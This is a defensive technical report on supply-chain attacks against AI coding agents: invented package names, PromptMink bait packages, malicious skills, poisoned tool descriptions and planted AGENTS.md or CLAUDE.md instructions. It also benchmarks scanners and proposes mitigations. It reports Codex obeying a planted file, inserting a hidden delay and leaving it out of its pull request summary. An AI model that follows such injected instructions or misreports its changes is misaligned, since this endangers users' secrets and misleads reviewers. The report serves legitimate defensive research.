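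The testers first submit the change as a pull request, which can't be merged until the manifest's mandatory owner reviews it. She sees the usual new version number and one unfamiliar command. The testers record a detection if she rejects the change because she questions why a date-conversion library needs to run anything during installation, but not if she rejects it because the version number is wrong.

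The workflow linter gives no warning about an install script planted in the manifest, because it checks only workflow files. The testers should record this as outside the linter's scope, not as a miss. An AI reviewer may not catch the script either, since Copilot's reviewer skips dependency-management files. An alert on any manifest change fires, but it also fires on every ordinary release, so it counts as a catch only if the person reading it recognises the script as the problem. A narrower alert for new install scripts identifies the script as the problem by itself.

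Suppose the owner approves the change anyway and nobody acts on the alert. The company publishes version 4.1.3 in its private registry, and a coding agent installs it. If the installer blocks install scripts by default, the number never reaches the testers' server. This prevents the harm, but nobody detects the change unless someone reads the installer's message and asks about the script. The folder prompt doesn't appear, because installing a package doesn't open its folder in an editor.

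The testers then simulate a stolen token by uploading the same two-line change directly to the private registry, without touching the repository. The owner has no change to review and nothing triggers either alert, so blocking install scripts is the only one of these defences that could still stop the attack. Comparing the new manifest with the previous version's would reveal the added script immediately. Cline's team made that comparison, but only after users had installed the release.

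## Packages that agents choose and install, and the scanners that check them

In the date library test, the company had already chosen the package that its coding agent installed, but agents often choose packages themselves. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a booking calendar to a website. The agent needs code that handles time zones, so it recalls a package name from its training or searches for one. It adds the name to the manifest and runs the installer, which downloads the package and its dependencies. The developer may first see the name in the finished pull request, after the package's code has run on her machine.

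An attacker who can influence which package name an agent picks doesn't have to get a change past any project's reviewers. The attacker may only need to publish a package under that name and wait for the agent to install it.

### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone can then register the missing name and publish malicious code under it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Neither npm nor PyPI reviews a new package before publishing it.

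*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, reports how often models name packages that do not exist when they write code. In the study, 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total.

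Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave. The best of them was no better than the best model of 2024. Models with public weights did much worse than the others in 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only such model in the new test, did not. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach the customers of several AI companies.

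An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names, but 26 of them were correct, because a Python program may refer to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. The corrected version excludes these names before checking the rest against the live registries.

Attackers have been slow to use these names. People registered about 1% of them within six months. Churilov accidentally made a list of some of the names public, but people registered those no faster than the unpublished ones. However, at least 23 of the names had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed. Attackers may have chosen those for another reason, such as a resemblance to a popular package.

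Both studies examined code that models wrote on request. An agent can look up a package name before using it, which should help. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested this idea on eight models, some of them very small. Retrieving reference material before answering cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, but several other techniques increased the share.

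Checking only that a package exists is not enough, because somebody may already have registered a name that the model invented. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), models that run on a user's own computer produced 179 package names that a classifier flagged as invented. About half of them existed on PyPI, so an agent that checked only for existence would have installed those. The paper describes them as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but the classifier relied on suspicious-looking package information, and one of the names, taskgraph, belongs to Mozilla. The share that could harm anyone is probably well below half.

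An invented package name can also spread when people copy the skills that contain it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces one such name to a commit on October 17, 2025, that added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills told agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name seems to blend two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the skills, and one translated them into Japanese. Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, to keep attackers from taking it. By then, 237 repositories contained the command.

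The command used npx, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. Eriksen's harmless placeholder got about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. Downloads of an unused package usually stop after that, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, concludes that agents were following the skills. This is plausible, although people copying the command by hand would produce the same downloads.

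### The PromptMink campaign

Attackers can also offer agents a working package that has malicious dependencies. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to a North Korean group called Famous Chollima. The attackers published bait packages and payload packages on npm. The bait packages performed useful cryptocurrency tasks, came with persuasive documentation and contained no malicious code themselves. Most of their dependencies were popular, harmless packages, but a few were payload packages, which stole passwords and keys.

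Because the bait and the payload were separate packages, the attackers could replace a payload that was removed and keep the bait's reputation. ReversingLabs began flagging the first payload, @hash-validator/v2, on September 25, 2025. npm removed it on October 7, and the attackers published identical code as @validate-sdk/v2 the same day and switched the bait to the new package. ReversingLabs counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months.

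On February 28, 2026, a commit that named Claude Opus as co-author added one of the bait packages, @solana-launchpad/sdk, to an automated cryptocurrency trading program called openpaw-graveyard. After that, anyone who ran the program also ran the payload, which could expose the keys to their crypto wallets. A month earlier, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had written that the same package had a function the bot needed.

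Pezo suggests that agents were the real targets and that the packages deceived them more easily than they deceived people. Two cases are too few to establish this. The co-author line shows that Claude helped write the commit, but not whether Claude or a person chose the package. Pezo argues more convincingly that attackers can test a lure on an AI model before they publish it, which they can't do with a human victim.

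*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious skill can also steer an agent towards an attacker's chosen package during ordinary coding tasks.

### Agents that follow altered setup instructions

Often the agent doesn't choose which packages to install, because the project's documentation lists them. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested whether agents notice when an attacker has altered that list. They built working Python projects and planted one change in each, for example in the README, the text file with setup instructions. They then asked agents to install the dependencies and check that the program worked, without mentioning security. A run counted as a detection only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing the package.

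The experiment covered seven models in four *frameworks*. A framework is the software around the model that runs its commands and determines when to ask the user's permission. These are the detections in five of the twelve scenarios, one of which the researchers ran with two different registries:

| Framework and model | Misspelled name | Plausible variant of a name | Unknown registry on the same machine | Unknown registry on the web | Registry hidden in the dependency list | Version with a known flaw |
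|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 29/30 | 19/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 30/30 | 23/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 1/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot, Sonnet 4.6 | 30/30 | 25/30 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/30 |
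| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 30/30 | 29/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 6/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30/30 | 30/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 | 0/30 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 29/30 | 2/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |

Agents were good at recognising misspelled package names but mostly poor at questioning where a package came from. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because models have read many security warnings about misspelled packages, whereas companies routinely add extra registries for legitimate reasons. Agents' performance on plausible variants of real names was in between. Cursor's agent installed variants such as azurecore, instead of the real azure-core, in 28 of 30 runs.

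The same model sometimes performed very differently in another framework. Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the same machine in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 when the researchers repeated the test at greater length in Copilot's command-line tool. With the registry on the web, Sonnet 4.6 caught none in Claude Code and all ten in Copilot. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to Claude Code's pause for approval before a command runs and the second to security advice in Copilot's built-in instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers changed the whole framework rather than testing these features separately. They also ran Copilot with a setting that skips approval, so the first comparison is partly between two permission settings.

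When Opus refused the package, it first downloaded the file without installing it, opened it, and found code that sent out passwords and keys. In the runs where Sonnet failed, it relied on the README and didn't inspect the package's contents. In a follow-up test, Sonnet installed the package ten times out of ten. Each time, it found the malicious code as soon as the researchers asked for a quick security review, but the code had already run.

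Asking agents beforehand works better, but only for the problem the request names. Telling the three Codex models to check where packages came from raised their detection of the hidden registry from 0% to 93%, but they still installed the flawed version every time. An instruction about known flaws raised Sonnet's detection of one flawed version from 2 runs in 10 to all 10. Human reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues also found more problems after a one-sentence instruction, so it seems sensible to put such checks into an agent's standing instructions. However, the person writing them has to anticipate each danger.

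All nine combinations refused to install a package that only an error message had recommended. However, 0DIN's *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* shows Claude Code running a hidden command from a repository with no malicious code, because the setup notes gave that step as the fix for a routine error.

### A check before the installer runs

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a Python program of about 400 lines that intercepts install commands in Claude Code and checks them without relying on the model's judgement. It compares the package's name with those of well-known packages, confirms that the package exists, and looks up its age, its source and any published flaws. It also reads dependency lists and installer settings to find registries that the command doesn't show. If any check fails, the command doesn't run.

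The check caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was meant for. It missed the package from the error message, which was a real package on PyPI, but every agent had already refused it. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, including tomli, whose name is one letter away from toml. The false-alarm rate may be higher for less popular packages and for the age check, which popular packages pass easily.

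The result of 10 out of 11 is weak evidence of how the check would do against future attacks, since the same people wrote the scenarios and the check. The check also handles only pip, Python's standard installer, and never reads a package's code. Even an equivalent check for npm would probably have let PromptMink's bait package through, because it had a name of its own, came from the official registry and had been there for about five months. A scanner has to examine the contents of the package and its dependencies to catch that campaign.

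### How package scanners work

The simplest scanners use rules to search a package for patterns common in malware, such as a command that downloads and runs a file. These rules are fast and easy to update, but they can match harmless text. The scanner OSSGadget raised many false alarms because README files and comments mentioned curl, a common download tool.

Data-flow analysis follows information through the program. If the date library read a password file and the contents later reached a function that sends data over the internet, the scanner would report the whole route. GuardDog, a scanner from Datadog, combines this method with rules.

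A sandbox scanner such as Packj runs the package in isolation and records what it does, so it can observe behaviour that is hard to predict from the code. Packj can also scan a package without running it.

A learned classifier is trained on packages that people have labelled malicious or harmless. It learns which measurable features, such as particular system calls or file types, separate the two groups, and scores new packages on those features. Its scores therefore depend on the malware in its training data.

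Language models can read a package's code and judge its purpose. SocketAI has a model write a report on the package and then challenge its own conclusions. IntelGuard searches a collection built from more than 8,000 reports on earlier attacks, then gives the model the most similar cases to compare with the new code.

### The 2026 study of npm scanners

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, ran 11 scanners in 16 versions on the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. They scored them with three measures. *Recall* is another name for the detection rate, here the share of malicious packages that a scanner flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged packages that really are malicious. *F1* combines the two:

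F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the best version of each scanner by F1, and both versions of Packj.

| Scanner | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model with earlier cases | 98.2% | 93.8% | 96.0% |
| GuardDog | Rules and data flow | 97.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| SAP | Learned classifier | 94.5% | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| ProfMal | Learned classifier, partly from running the code | 97.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
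| MalPacDetector | Learned classifier | 98.0% | 73.8% | 84.2% |
| Cerebro | Learned classifier | 99.2% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Packj, running the package | Sandbox | 56.8% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Packj, reading the package | Rules | 50.4% | 98.7% | 66.7% |
| OSSGadget | Rules | 50.4% | 91.6% | 65.0% |
| GENIE | Data flow | 99.8% | 46.1% | 63.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 98.2% | 44.4% | 61.2% |

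The eleventh scanner, EMPHunter, ranks packages by how unusual their install scripts are. Guo and colleagues repeatedly hid one malicious package among 111 harmless ones, and EMPHunter put it in the top ten about 80% of the time. They tested it only on malware that had an install script.

IntelGuard had the highest F1, 95.98%, but F1 can be misleading. A program that flagged every package in this collection would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 47% and an F1 of 64%. That F1 is higher than those of GENIE and SocketAI, which raise few false alarms and would be far more useful. Every scanner's precision would also be lower in daily use, where malicious packages are much rarer.

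False-alarm rates carry over better. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless packages (108), while the version of Packj that reads packages without running them flagged 86% (6,234). Guo and colleagues took the harmless packages from the most downloaded on npm, which tend to be large and to set off more false alarms than randomly selected packages would.

IntelGuard and SocketAI both used GPT-4.1 mini, but their recall differed by 49 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that SocketAI's self-criticism often overturned correct verdicts, and that it examined no more than 20 files in a package. They had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial service may do better.

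Some features of the test favoured particular scanners. The researchers used GuardDog and OSSGadget to find the suspicious parts of each package, and experts then decided from those parts whether the package belonged in the malicious collection. This could have removed malware that both scanners handle badly. The reports that IntelGuard uses may describe some of the same malware that it had to detect. Somebody had already caught all 6,420 malicious packages, so a recall of 94% doesn't show how much of the malware on npm goes unnoticed.

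### The same system call in a build script and a theft

A JavaScript package can start another program with a single call. A build script may use this call to start a compiler, while malicious code may use it to start a program that sends passwords to an attacker's server. Guo and colleagues call this the gap between capability (what code can do) and intent (what it is for). They argue that a scanner's precision and recall depend mainly on how it handles this gap.

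The version of Packj that reads code flags any call that could do harm. It misses almost no malware, but it also flags popular harmless packages that start programs or use the network. GENIE requires much stronger evidence. One of its rules for data theft applies only when at least three kinds of system information reach the same web destination, so the rule misses a package that steals only one or two. GuardDog does better than either because it looks for a complete route from sensitive data to the network and keeps a list of install scripts known to be legitimate.

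Intent is easier to infer from several actions than from one. Reading the computer's name can be legitimate, but a date library has no reason to read it and send it to an unknown address. On average, the scanners detected 40% of packages that only collected data about the machine, 72% of those that only sent data out, and 85% of those that did both.

This also helps explain why one version of SAP detected 87% of the malware that attackers published in 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler. The average number of sensitive calls in a malicious package fell from 12.5 to 6.8 over those two years, and about 80% of all the malware in the collection used no concealment. A classifier that counts features has little to distinguish a short, plain malicious package from a harmless one that is just as short and plain.

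IntelGuard detected more than 91% of the malware in every period from 2021 on. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the way it compares the purpose of the code with earlier cases. But IntelGuard is a 2026 tool tested on older malware. Finding out whether its detection rate holds up better over time than SAP's did would require testing it on attacks that appeared after its collection was complete.

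In 1,362 of the malicious packages, or 21.2%, the whole attack was in the manifest's install script, with nothing malicious in any JavaScript file. Scanners that read only code files can't detect these attacks. Scanners that also read the manifest can, but not easily, because legitimate tools use install scripts in the same way. Guo and colleagues suggest disabling install scripts for untrusted packages, which stops these attacks even if nobody recognises them. Disabling install scripts wouldn't have stopped openpaw-graveyard from running PromptMink's payload, which the program loaded as an ordinary dependency.

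PromptMink creates two more problems for scanners. The bait package is itself harmless, so a scan has to include its dependencies. The attackers also later moved the malicious code from readable JavaScript into compiled programs. This change was conspicuous at first because it increased the payload from 5.1 kilobytes to about 85 megabytes, which is unusually large for a package that is supposed to check data.

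Scanning every dependency takes time. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that the average npm package relies on 79 packages by other people. At the speeds they measured, GuardDog would need about three and a half minutes to scan that many, and SocketAI more than three hours. The researchers recommend running a fast scanner on every package and a language model only on those the scanner flags. This saves money, but the language model never examines malware that the fast scanner missed. Running two scanners on every package and flagging it if either one does can catch more malware, but can also raise more false alarms. IntelGuard and MalPacDetector together reached an F1 of 97.02%, whereas adding Packj to GuardDog cut precision from 97% to 50%.

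### Waiting periods

A waiting period, such as npm's minimum release age setting, gives scanners' warnings time to have an effect before an agent installs a new version.

Waiting before installing a new release can work very well against hijacked releases of popular packages. Bagmar and Saraf note that the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 had more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours. Cline's unauthorised release lasted about eight hours. Anyone who waited a day would have avoided both. Waiting doesn't depend on someone else being harmed first, because scanners fetch new packages on the first day, as the early downloads of react-codeshift illustrate.

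PromptMink shows that waiting a week before installing a package can fail if a company relies on npm to remove bad packages in that time. @hash-validator/v2 was removed from npm twelve days after ReversingLabs first warned about it, so even a version published on the day of the warning would have outlasted the wait. Its replacement was still getting new versions on March 24, 2026, more than five months after it first appeared, although ReversingLabs had been detecting it since October. A company that waited a week and then checked for warnings could have avoided the replacement.

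The wait has to apply to every dependency as well as the package the agent named. Otherwise, an old and reputable package can bring in malicious code published that morning. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so most teams will need a way to make exceptions. A person should grant these, since an attacker can easily describe a malicious release as an urgent fix and an agent may believe it.

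### Approved lists and human sign-off

With an approved-package list, the agent can install only packages that someone has already approved, usually from a private registry that holds copies of them. This blocks invented names, lookalikes and unknown registries without having to recognise them as malicious. Bagmar and Saraf propose a looser rule that applies to registries instead of individual packages. The installer accepts the official registry and the company's own, and asks the user to confirm any other before using it.

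A list of approved packages is only as reliable as the review each package gets before it is added. If a hurried developer approves @solana-launchpad/sdk because its documentation looks professional, the list will allow it every time. The list should also specify exact versions of each package and its dependencies, because a list of names alone would accept a hijacked release of an approved package. Maintaining the list takes the most work for teams whose agents try many new libraries. If approvals take days, developers may look for a way around it.

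Asking a person to confirm each installation takes less work to set up, but the prompt often gives them little information to judge by. The npx prompt shows the package's name and asks whether to proceed. Eriksen expects most people, like agents, to say yes. He didn't measure this, but react-codeshift is a believable name, and the prompt wouldn't have shown that the package was less than a week old.

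A better approval prompt would show the date of the package's first release, its publisher, any install script, any scanner warnings and where the agent found the name. It should also appear rarely, since Vyskočil and colleagues expect users who face constant requests to choose "allow all". Agents could install approved versions freely, and the prompt could appear only when a package, or a new dependency of one, is not yet on the approved list. The person can then ask a specific question before anything runs, such as why a trading program that already has a hash function needs another package to validate hashes.

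## Skills, plugins and instruction files

An approved-package list controls which code an agent may install, but an agent also acts on text it reads. In spring 2026, a skill called money-radar offered to compare banks, brokers and crypto exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Unit 42 found it on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The skill's instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher used before answering any financial question, and always to use the referral links in that list, which earned the publisher money. The skill contained no malware, but users got sales pitches that looked like impartial advice.

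A scanner that looks for malicious code will find none in a skill that does harm only through its written instructions. Searching for suspicious sentences isn't enough either, because whether an instruction is harmful depends on what the skill claims to do. An instruction to use one company's links, for example, would be proper in a skill for ordering from that company.

### What the agent reads, and when

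A skill's main file, SKILL.md, starts with a short header that gives the skill's name and purpose. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads only this header when a session starts. If a user's request matches the header, the agent loads the rest of the file and follows it, running the skill's scripts where the instructions call for them. A skill can also contain other documents, which the agent opens only when it needs them.

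A tool server sends the agent a name, a description and a list of inputs for each of its tools, so a malicious description can influence the agent even if it never uses the tool. A repository instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, applies to all work in a project. A plugin can install several of these parts at once.

| Text | When the agent reads it | What it mainly influences |
|---|---|---|
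| Skill header | At the start of a session | Whether the agent uses the skill |
| Skill instructions | When a request matches the header | How the agent does that task |
| A skill's further documents | When the instructions refer to them | One step, such as installation |
| Tool descriptions | When the agent gets the server's list of tools | Which tools it uses and what data it gives them |
| Tool results | After each use of a tool | The agent's next action |
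| Repository instruction file | When the agent works in the project | Every task there |

These texts have no permissions of their own, but they influence how the agent uses the user's permissions. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, point out that models treat tool descriptions as trusted context. Agents also trust instruction files by design, because developers need some way to give them a project's rules. But an agent can't easily tell whether the project's developers or an attacker wrote the file.

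### How many skills are malicious?

Guo and colleagues cite the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or about 2%. They also cite Antiy, another security company, which reported that attackers had uploaded 1,184 malicious skills there. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts this at roughly 20% of the skills listed. Such percentages quickly went out of date. Koi, which also scans the marketplace, saw it grow from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 by February 16, 2026. Over the same period, its count of malicious skills rose from 341 to 824, but their share fell from 12% to under 8%.

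Over 26% of the skills in major marketplaces have at least one security weakness. This figure is higher than the malware counts but isn't comparable to them, because an honest author can introduce a weakness by mistake.

Even the confirmed counts measure uploads better than danger. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 569 of which came from two accounts. About 86% used the same method of requiring the user or agent to install a fake "prerequisite" first. A count also gives a skill that nobody installed the same weight as a popular one. Zenity (2026) reports that one malicious skill got more than 250,000 installs while going undetected for several months.

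A skill can also become malicious after someone has checked it. In July 2026, an attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and its skills under a similar name. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the copied skills appeared on the registry skills.sh on July 5 and were identical to the harmless originals. On July 11, the attacker added a setup document that told agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The skills kept their names and install counts and were on the registry's trending list that day.

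By August 2, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. Zenity Labs warns that this total adds up the counts for related skills and doesn't measure unique users. Several of the skills each had close to 300,000 installs, so if people usually installed them together, the number of separate installations may be closer to 300,000. The total isn't the number of victims either, because some people installed the skills before July 11, and the theft happened only if an agent followed the new instructions or ran the attacker's altered copy of Paperclip.

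The same attacker put similar password-stealing code into two PyPI packages in July. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. The skills were probably harder to check because their main files described legitimate tasks and the program that stole credentials was on the attacker's server. More companies may also be monitoring PyPI. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users had to delete installed copies themselves.

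### How MalSkillBench built its test

A few campaigns dominate the real malware, so Guo and colleagues generated most of their test collection. They used a language model with its safety refusals removed to insert attacks into copies of popular harmless skills. They gave the model examples of real malicious packages and known prompt injections to work from. Some attacks were in code, some were in written instructions, and some needed both.

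The researchers then ran each skill in an isolated container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and gave the agent a task the skill claimed to perform. For attacks involving code, they looked for evidence such as a connection to a particular address. Attacks on the agent's reasoning often leave no such trace, so a second language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the agent's response. If a skill failed, the first model could revise and retry it up to three times. Of 3,757 skills, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for code attacks, 91.9% for mixed attacks and 75.8% for instruction attacks.

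An instruction attack also passed if the agent recognised and refused it. Guo and colleagues reasonably argue that the skill still contained something a scanner should flag, but 75.8% is therefore not the rate at which instruction attacks succeeded. Including refused attacks may also make the test easier than real life, because a competent attacker would be unlikely to publish instructions that the agent had already refused in a trial.

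The final collection had 3,944 malicious skills: the generated ones, the 703 from ClawHub and 27 from scanners' own test suites. The researchers added 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills as harmless examples. They judged these harmless based on the marketplace's screening and the skills' popularity, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be correct detections.

### What the scanners caught

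Guo and colleagues tested ten tools on this collection, including VirusTotal, a general malware service. They ran Cisco's and Sentry's scanners both with and without a language model, which gives twelve sets of results.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full version | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
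| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard | Rules | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 6.1% |
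| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 21.5% |

The last scanner flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones. Sentry's full version missed very few malicious skills, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in a marketplace. If 20 of every 1,000 skills were malicious, it would flag nearly all 20 along with about 230 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real.

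Most scanners did worse when the attack was in the instructions. These are the detection rates for the generated skills:

| Scanner | Code attacks | Instruction attacks | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full version | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco, with language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

*MalSkillBench* claims in its abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on instruction attacks, but in these results Sentry did only slightly worse on them. The claim fits the other scanners better. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught only about a third of the skills that, roughly like money-radar, inserted biased or false content into the agent's answers.

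Ordinary package scanners caught few malicious skills. GuardDog caught 15% of them, compared with about 90% of the malicious packages in the npm study. Tools for detecting prompt injection either missed most attacks or flagged nearly everything, and one flagged all 4,000 harmless skills. Combining the two kinds of tool didn't solve the problem, since neither compares what a skill does with its stated purpose.

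On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9%. Most of those skills delivered conventional malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. Only 12 tried to change the agent's goals, identity or instructions. A marketplace could therefore have stopped most known attacks with VirusTotal. ClawHub added VirusTotal and another scanner, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked between February and May 2026. Two of the five, including money-radar, relied on instructions to make money from users. Another had a file so large that scanners may have skipped it. Scanners should report skipped files as unchecked.

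### SkillGate's cheaper check

Reading every skill in full with a language model takes time and money. SkillGate, a free program, is designed to avoid most of that work. It intercepts a common command for installing skills and can also check what tool servers send to an agent. It first searches the text for 530 suspicious patterns, such as a reference to a file of cloud passwords. If it finds none, it lets the text through. Otherwise, it sends the passages around the matches to GPT-5.4 mini, which classifies them as safe, suspicious or malicious.

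Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 harmless skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones written by hand. The rates for methods that used a language model are averages of three runs.

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% | 540 |
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Language model reading each file in full | 80.4% | 1.8% | 1,650 |
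| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% | 0 |
| Cisco, rules only | 47.3% | 17.4% | 0 |
| Cisco, with language model | 18.0% | 0.7% | 1,650 |

The patterns missed 15 of the 150 malicious skills, so those were never passed to the model. The model wrongly cleared about 20 more, but it also removed nearly all the false alarms.

SkillGate sent the model 77% less text than a full reading and took an average of 0.8 seconds per skill, compared with 6.3 seconds for Cisco's scanner with a language model. A full reading caught about five more malicious skills than SkillGate and raised about nine more false alarms. A full reading used only around 1,800 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one), so a team that installs a few dozen skills gains little from sending less text. The reduction matters more to a registry, or to a company that checks every reply from a tool server.

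The test assumed that attackers didn't know about SkillGate, although its patterns are public. The test's eight types of attack mostly involved commands and concealed code, so the results provide little evidence about skills like money-radar. For a new installation, SkillGate checks only the text in the skill's Markdown files, so it could miss malicious code in a separate script if nothing in those files looked suspicious.

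Using the same language model in both tests, Cisco's scanner detected 92.7% of malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 18.0% in Yang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different skills, and Yang and colleagues counted only the scanner's most severe warnings, which also explains its few false alarms. AI-Infra-Guard's results vary too. Yang, Zheng and colleagues at Tencent, who developed it, report a detection rate of up to 99.7% on their own test, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. A buyer comparing scanners needs results from the same skills, with the same model and warning threshold.

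### From packages to instructions and back

The fake prerequisites on ClawHub used instructions to get malicious software installed, but an attack can also start with malicious software that plants instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team built a malicious dependency for a small program. The dependency checked whether it was running inside OpenAI's Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. A developer had asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex followed the planted file, added a five-minute delay to the program and did not mention the delay in its pull request summary.

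NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI replied that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk from a malicious dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the dependency could already run code. But the attack gives that code a second way to do harm. Codex put the change into a pull request under its own name, with a misleading description. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed the delay, though it was visible in the changed lines.

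Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that researchers found the SANDWORM_MODE worm in at least 19 npm packages. The worm added a rogue tool server to AI applications' settings, so the assistants treated the server as one the user had chosen. According to SC Media, the server's tools had ordinary names related to indexing and checking code, but their descriptions contained prompt injection.

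CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) shows how hard such activity is to detect on a developer's computer. Its engineers studied 14 of the worm's behaviours. Nine produced some usable signal, but only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. Much of the worm's activity looked normal because AI assistants and build pipelines also start programs, edit settings and publish packages. The worm also waited two to four days on developers' computers before its main attack, by which time a company might no longer have the installation records that would explain the attack.

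In May 2026, the TrapDoor campaign planted instructions in CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, the equivalent file for the Cursor editor. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* reports 34 malicious packages across npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. The attackers also sent pull requests to well-known AI projects, including LangChain. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the planted text used invisible characters. According to Bitcoinist, the text was meant to get assistants to run a supposed security scan that would find and send out secrets.

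Gridinsoft's *TrapDoor Hits npm, PyPI and Crates.io With AI Config Poisoning* points out that a person reading an instruction file might miss text hidden with invisible characters, while the assistant could still read it. A simple program can find these characters without understanding the message. Some languages and emoji use them legitimately, but few instruction files should need them, so a project can reasonably block them until someone has checked the file.

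### Pinning text and approving updates

A team can record a hash of each skill it approves and make the agent refuse any copy that doesn't match. Someone who approved the Paperclip lookalike on July 5 would have kept the harmless version when the attacker changed it six days later. The hash has to cover the whole folder, because the attacker put the new instructions in a separate document. Even a hash of the whole folder doesn't cover content that the skill downloads later, so the publisher of money-radar could change its recommendations at any time without editing the skill.

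Tool descriptions need the same protection, since a server can send a harmless description when the user approves it and a malicious one later. The agent's software can hash the list of tools each time it connects, and stop before the model reads any changed text. This doesn't cover the tools' replies or the server's own code, so a server could start copying the data it receives without changing its description.

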